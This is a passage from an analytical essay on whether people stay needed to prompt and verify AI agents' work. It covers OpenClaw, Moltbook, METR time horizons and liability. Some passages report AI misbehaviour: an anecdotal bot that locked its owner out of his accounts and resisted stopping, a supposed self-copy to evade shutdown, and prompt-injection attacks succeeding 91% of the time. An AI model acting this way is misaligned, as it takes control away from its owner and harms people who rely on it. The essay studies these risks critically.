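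The payroll data fit this worry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. Companies may be valuing experience more while giving fewer people the chance to gain it. A few years of data can't show whether a shortage of experts will follow.

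Srinivasan's own views make the objection harder to dismiss. According to a16z, the April 2026 episode covered "why shortcuts only work for experts". An expert can safely let AI skip steps because she is likely to notice when the result is wrong. But a person using AI to do an unfamiliar job is not an expert in it, so the remark limits both the "any job" and "everyone a CEO" claims. He can reconcile the remark with those claims by saying that beginners should stick to work where a passable result is good enough, but that doesn't explain where the specialists who supply the polish will come from.

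Catalini answers that AI can also speed up learning. In the "augmented economy" he hopes for, AI identifies what young people are good at and helps them master it much sooner. This may happen, but it probably depends on how people use the tools. The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* used an agent to finish a task and understood less as a result. An AI tutor that made them explain the code might have had the opposite effect.

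Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defended a related view in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026 (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He expects AI to amplify people's abilities, and argued that those who agree should build skills that complement it, along with agency, taste and judgement. People who expect AI to replace everything they do may sensibly try to get rich before their skills become worthless, but he argued that if they are wrong, they will miss perhaps the best time in history to build those complementary skills.

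His claims are more careful than Srinivasan's slogans. He expects future jobs to be radically different, and his framework, which treats AI as a "normal technology" on the scale of the industrial revolution, holds only until some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) summarised the reason as bottlenecks in decisions, testing, evaluation and process, much of which has to happen outside the lab. These bottlenecks resemble Srinivasan's two ends.

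Narayanan's argument about skills gives people who think amplification is likely a good reason to keep learning. It is weaker as evidence that amplification will prevail, because the opposite mistake is serious too. A person could spend years on a skill that AI then makes worthless. The argument is also advice to individuals, so it doesn't show how many of them will have work. If all ten translators improved their judgement, the agency would probably produce better translations, but it would still need only three people unless its clients ordered more.

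## Whether AI agents can now do the prompting and verifying

The translation agency still needs three people because somebody has to find out what clients want and check the translations. If agents could do both, it might need no one. In his essay, Srinivasan gave three reasons why they couldn't: agents did not set complex goals, did not verify outputs properly, and relied on people to observe the situation and type in what they saw. Healthcare Economist's *AI Quotation* reprinted the first two reasons on 4 August 2025, so he was describing agents no newer than that summer's. Agents can now collect much more of the context, but the evidence is less clear on whether they can set complex goals and verify outputs properly.

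### The debate with Nathan Labenz

The objection that AI might stop needing people predates the thesis, and Nathan Labenz put it to Srinivasan in their December 2023 debate on Cognitive Revolution. In his introduction, Labenz said their most consequential disagreement was about how independent AI would become over the next five to ten years. He saw "at least a significant chance" of systems so independent that their behaviour would become the main driver of world history. Srinivasan expected massive economic and social disruption, but he thought AI would have to exist in symbiosis with people because computers can't replicate themselves without human support.

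Labenz summarised three further reasons Srinivasan gave. Even a decentralised program like the Bitcoin network needs people to keep it running. An AI that wanted to control the physical world would have to direct either large numbers of people, who are hard to control, or agile robots, which didn't exist yet. And people can find inputs that paralyse a model, especially if its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. The last reason had some experimental support, since the research group FAR AI had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any good human player would easily defeat.

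These are reasons to think that people could stop an AI, not that they have to instruct it. A bakery can't operate without the electricity company, but the electricity company doesn't decide what to bake or check the bread. AI could likewise depend on people for chips and power and still choose its own tasks and check its own results. Srinivasan could therefore win the debate with Labenz and still be wrong that AI needs people to do the prompting and verifying.

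Elsewhere in the conversation, he made the more relevant argument that AI was "absolutely amazing" where the rules stay the same, as they do in chess and (more or less) in English grammar. The rules change in a market because other traders notice a successful strategy and start trading against it. Labenz agreed that AI at the time was good at tasks but not at whole jobs, since somebody had to define a good result. This view, expressed a year and a half before the post, is close to "middle-to-middle".

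Few people seem to have cited agents in reply to Srinivasan's 2025 post. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from people writing about other subjects, though it still tests his claim.

### Setting goals

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attracted wide attention in early 2026. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that it can manage calendars, browse the web, shop online and write emails. If the owner of the physiotherapy clinic connected such an agent to her email and phone records, it might notice that callers were giving up and propose a booking page. In Srinivasan's account of the 2025 tools, that idea had to come from her. But she would still have chosen which accounts to connect, and therefore which problems the agent could notice. It also wouldn't know that she would rather see fewer patients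 unless she had written that down.

Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post, seemed to show agents with much more freedom. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht and his agent built it with OpenClaw in January 2026. Within five days the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. In *Import AI 443* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described its conversation as driven by agents rather than people. One agent started a forum where others could report the site's bugs, apparently without being asked. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded that it was "already clearly wrong" to expect intelligent AIs without agency or goals.

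It is hard to know how much of this the agents decided for themselves. Ma pointed out that people may have written some of the most sensational posts or prompted bots to write them. Platformer reported that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were fake, though it thought bots had generated much of the site. Even when a bot wrote the whole post, its owner may have chosen the subject.

In posts on X in early 2026, including one from February titled "Not Your Keys, Not Your Bots", Srinivasan answered that people remain "upstream" of the agents. He compared Moltbook to a park where people let their robot dogs bark at each other, with the prompt as the leash.

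"Upstream" is a weaker claim than the one he made about prompting in 2025, when he wrote that using agents took "a lot of effort". Suppose the clinic's owner writes three sentences of standing instructions in January, and her agent completes 400 jobs by June. She is upstream of all 400 but has spent almost no time prompting, too little for any business to budget for. If "upstream" means only that a person started the agent, the claim can hardly be false, because people build AI systems and switch them on. Even an AI that ran a company alone for ten years would have somebody upstream.

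The leash is a better idea because it implies something that can fail, namely that the owner can still steer the agent and stop it. *Welcome to Moltbook* retells the story of a bot whose owner told it to "save the environment". The bot reportedly spammed the site, locked its owner out of his accounts and carried on for four hours, until someone unplugged the small computer it ran on. The commentary suggests the story may have begun as a joke that got out of hand, so it is poor evidence about what agents do. But it is still a useful example because the owner had written the prompt, and so was upstream, yet couldn't steer the bot. He could stop it only by having the power cut, and even that would have failed if the bot had first copied itself to a rented server. The 2026 claim can therefore be tested by asking how much instruction an agent needs for each job and whether its owner can still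 stop it.

The same commentary partly supports Srinivasan's original point. It lists the user's need to "figure out, imagine and specify what you want" among the barriers to a good AI assistant, and says people underestimate this barrier. An agent that acts on its own initiative doesn't remove the difficulty. It may even make a vague instruction more harmful, since the agent can do more with it before anyone notices.

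### Gathering context

Srinivasan's claim that people have to type in the context has held up least well. An agent with access to the clinic's calendar and patient records can find out that one therapist is away on Thursdays and how many patients are over seventy. In 2025 the owner had to think of these facts and put them in the prompt.

She still has to supply whatever nobody has recorded, such as how a patient reacted when the receptionist mentioned online booking. Umang Bhatt of the University of Cambridge wrote about this work in the magazine Noema in March 2026. CHIA's *New Article on Humans as AI Sensors Published in Noema Magazine* (2026) quotes him as saying that people are becoming "the gatherers", who collect the offline signals their agents need.

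Bhatt and Srinivasan agree that AI needs people for this, but Srinivasan's user resembles a chief executive and Bhatt's resembles a sensor. *Agents Prompt People*, an October 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, is about financial agents whose work spans days. Clark has predicted that agents will post paid tasks for people to do. If the agent works out what it is missing and asks for it, a person remains at the start of the task but needs much less skill to be useful. That would weaken Srinivasan's claim that better writers get more from AI.

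Machines may also learn to collect more of this information themselves. In the 2023 debate on Cognitive Revolution, Labenz described a test kitchen at Google where robots practised household tasks. As he understood it, when a robot got stuck, a remote operator showed it what to do, and the recording became training data. If this method works, the robots will need help less often over time.

For now, the access its owner allows may limit an agent's context more than its ability does. OpenClaw had access to private data, read web pages and messages from strangers, and could send information out. Platformer warned that anyone could therefore trick the agent into following instructions hidden in a web page. In one test reported in *Welcome to Moltbook*, 91% of such attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. A careful owner will connect fewer accounts to such an agent and keep typing in some of the context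 herself.

### How long agents can work alone

METR, which ran the trials of how AI affects developers' speed, also estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the AI on the same tasks. The AI's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes in March 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6's at about 14.5 hours in February 2026. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model. Stronger models have come out since.

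This is rapid progress in the middle of the task. The time horizon is much weaker evidence about the ends, prompting and verifying, because METR's researchers write the instructions and decide how to score the results. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. In METR's original study, the time horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter than those for 50%.

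The success rate also affects how people spend their time. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. They spend 20 minutes checking each result and redo every failed task from scratch.

| Hours of human work | No agents | 50% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | – | 33 | 33 |
| Doing or redoing tasks | 300 | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 300 | 183 | 48 |

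If the agents succeed at half the tasks, they save 39% of the hours, but checking accounts for only 18% of the remaining human work. Most of the rest is still in the middle, redoing failed tasks. At 95% success, checking accounts for 69%. On these assumptions, checking would take more time than redoing only if the agents succeeded at more than 89% of tasks. The example probably exaggerates the redoing, since a researcher can often rescue a failed attempt with a hint, and some of that help would count as prompting. Still, Srinivasan's economic claim seems to require agents that can finish most of the work but still need checking.

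### Verifying the output

Andrej Karpathy argued that the best predictor of what AI will learn to do is whether a task is verifiable, because a system can practise anything that a machine can score (quoted in Willison, November 2025). Programmers used to write out a program's steps by hand, but in machine learning they specify an objective, and a training process searches for a neural network that meets it. Karpathy had complained earlier in 2025 that language models did little to help people judge code, but his later argument implies that machines will take over much of the checking.

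He gave three conditions for this kind of practice: the system can start again after each attempt, it can make a great many attempts, and an automated process rewards the good ones. Preventing double bookings on the clinic's page meets all three, because a program can create an empty calendar, send it thousands of overlapping requests and count the clashes. Finding out whether elderly patients will trust the page meets none of them well, because the clinic can't repeat their first impression and has to wait weeks for an answer. Srinivasan's example of markets fails these conditions for a similar reason, since nobody can rerun last month with different trades and see how everyone else would have reacted.

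If Karpathy is right, checking is the first part of a task to be automated wherever a good check exists, because the check must exist before training starts. This is the reverse of Srinivasan's thesis, in which AI does the middle of the task and people still check the result. But an automatic check covers only what somebody thought to measure. A clinic's booking page could pass every test for clashing appointments and still let a stranger download the patient list.

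Mathematics is the clearest case. The program Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so for these proofs a computer can do the job that Srinivasan thought required someone like Terence Tao. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, but this is usually far less work than checking the argument.

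A proof in ordinary mathematical prose fits Srinivasan's description much better. Even if an AI supplies all the ideas, specialists have to read the argument line by line before anyone can rely on it. In principle, somebody could translate that proof into Lean too. Most work outside mathematics can't be translated this way, because nobody can write a formal statement of "good enough for the clinic's patients". Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish that the theorem was worth proving.

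### Reasons to keep a person anyway

An AI can be good at checking and still fail too unpredictably for anyone to leave it unsupervised. Suppose a business has 100 kinds of job for an agent. The agent always gets 80 of them right, and gets each of the other 20 right nine times out of ten. If the business tries each kind once, it will see about two failures, even though 20 kinds sometimes go wrong, so it could skip checks that were worth paying for.

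Error rates also don't measure how serious the errors are. Brooker (2026), who works on cloud software at Amazon Web Services, called for tests that measure the severity of an agent's failures. A common score, pass@10, counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. He argued that this means little if the other nine were seriously wrong in ways that are hard to spot. He also wanted tests to cover what happens after the code is written, including security, running costs and whether the service stays up. An agent that does well at fixing code may still leave people a lot to verify.

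More reliable models would weaken these arguments, but someone would still have to answer for the result. In *Own the Outer Loop* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani argued that somebody must be able to explain what an agent changed, why that was safe and what will happen if the judgement was wrong. In the passage that CHIA quoted, Bhatt likewise included "bearers of liability" among the roles that people play in these systems. A patient whose records leak can sue the clinic but not the agent, which gives the owner a reason to stay involved even if the agent is better at checking code.

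Similarly, an agent needs authority to start a task. It may be able to identify the right booking system for a clinic, but the money belongs to the owner, so the agent can spend it only with her permission. Laws and contracts create this limit, so it could long outlast the technical ones, or disappear quickly if companies found it profitable to give agents larger budgets.

A person can be liable for an agent's work, or have authority over it, while doing little herself. If the owner approves all 400 of her agent's jobs without reading them, she is responsible for them all despite having verified none. She would have to do more only if a court, a regulator or her insurer refused to accept such approvals.
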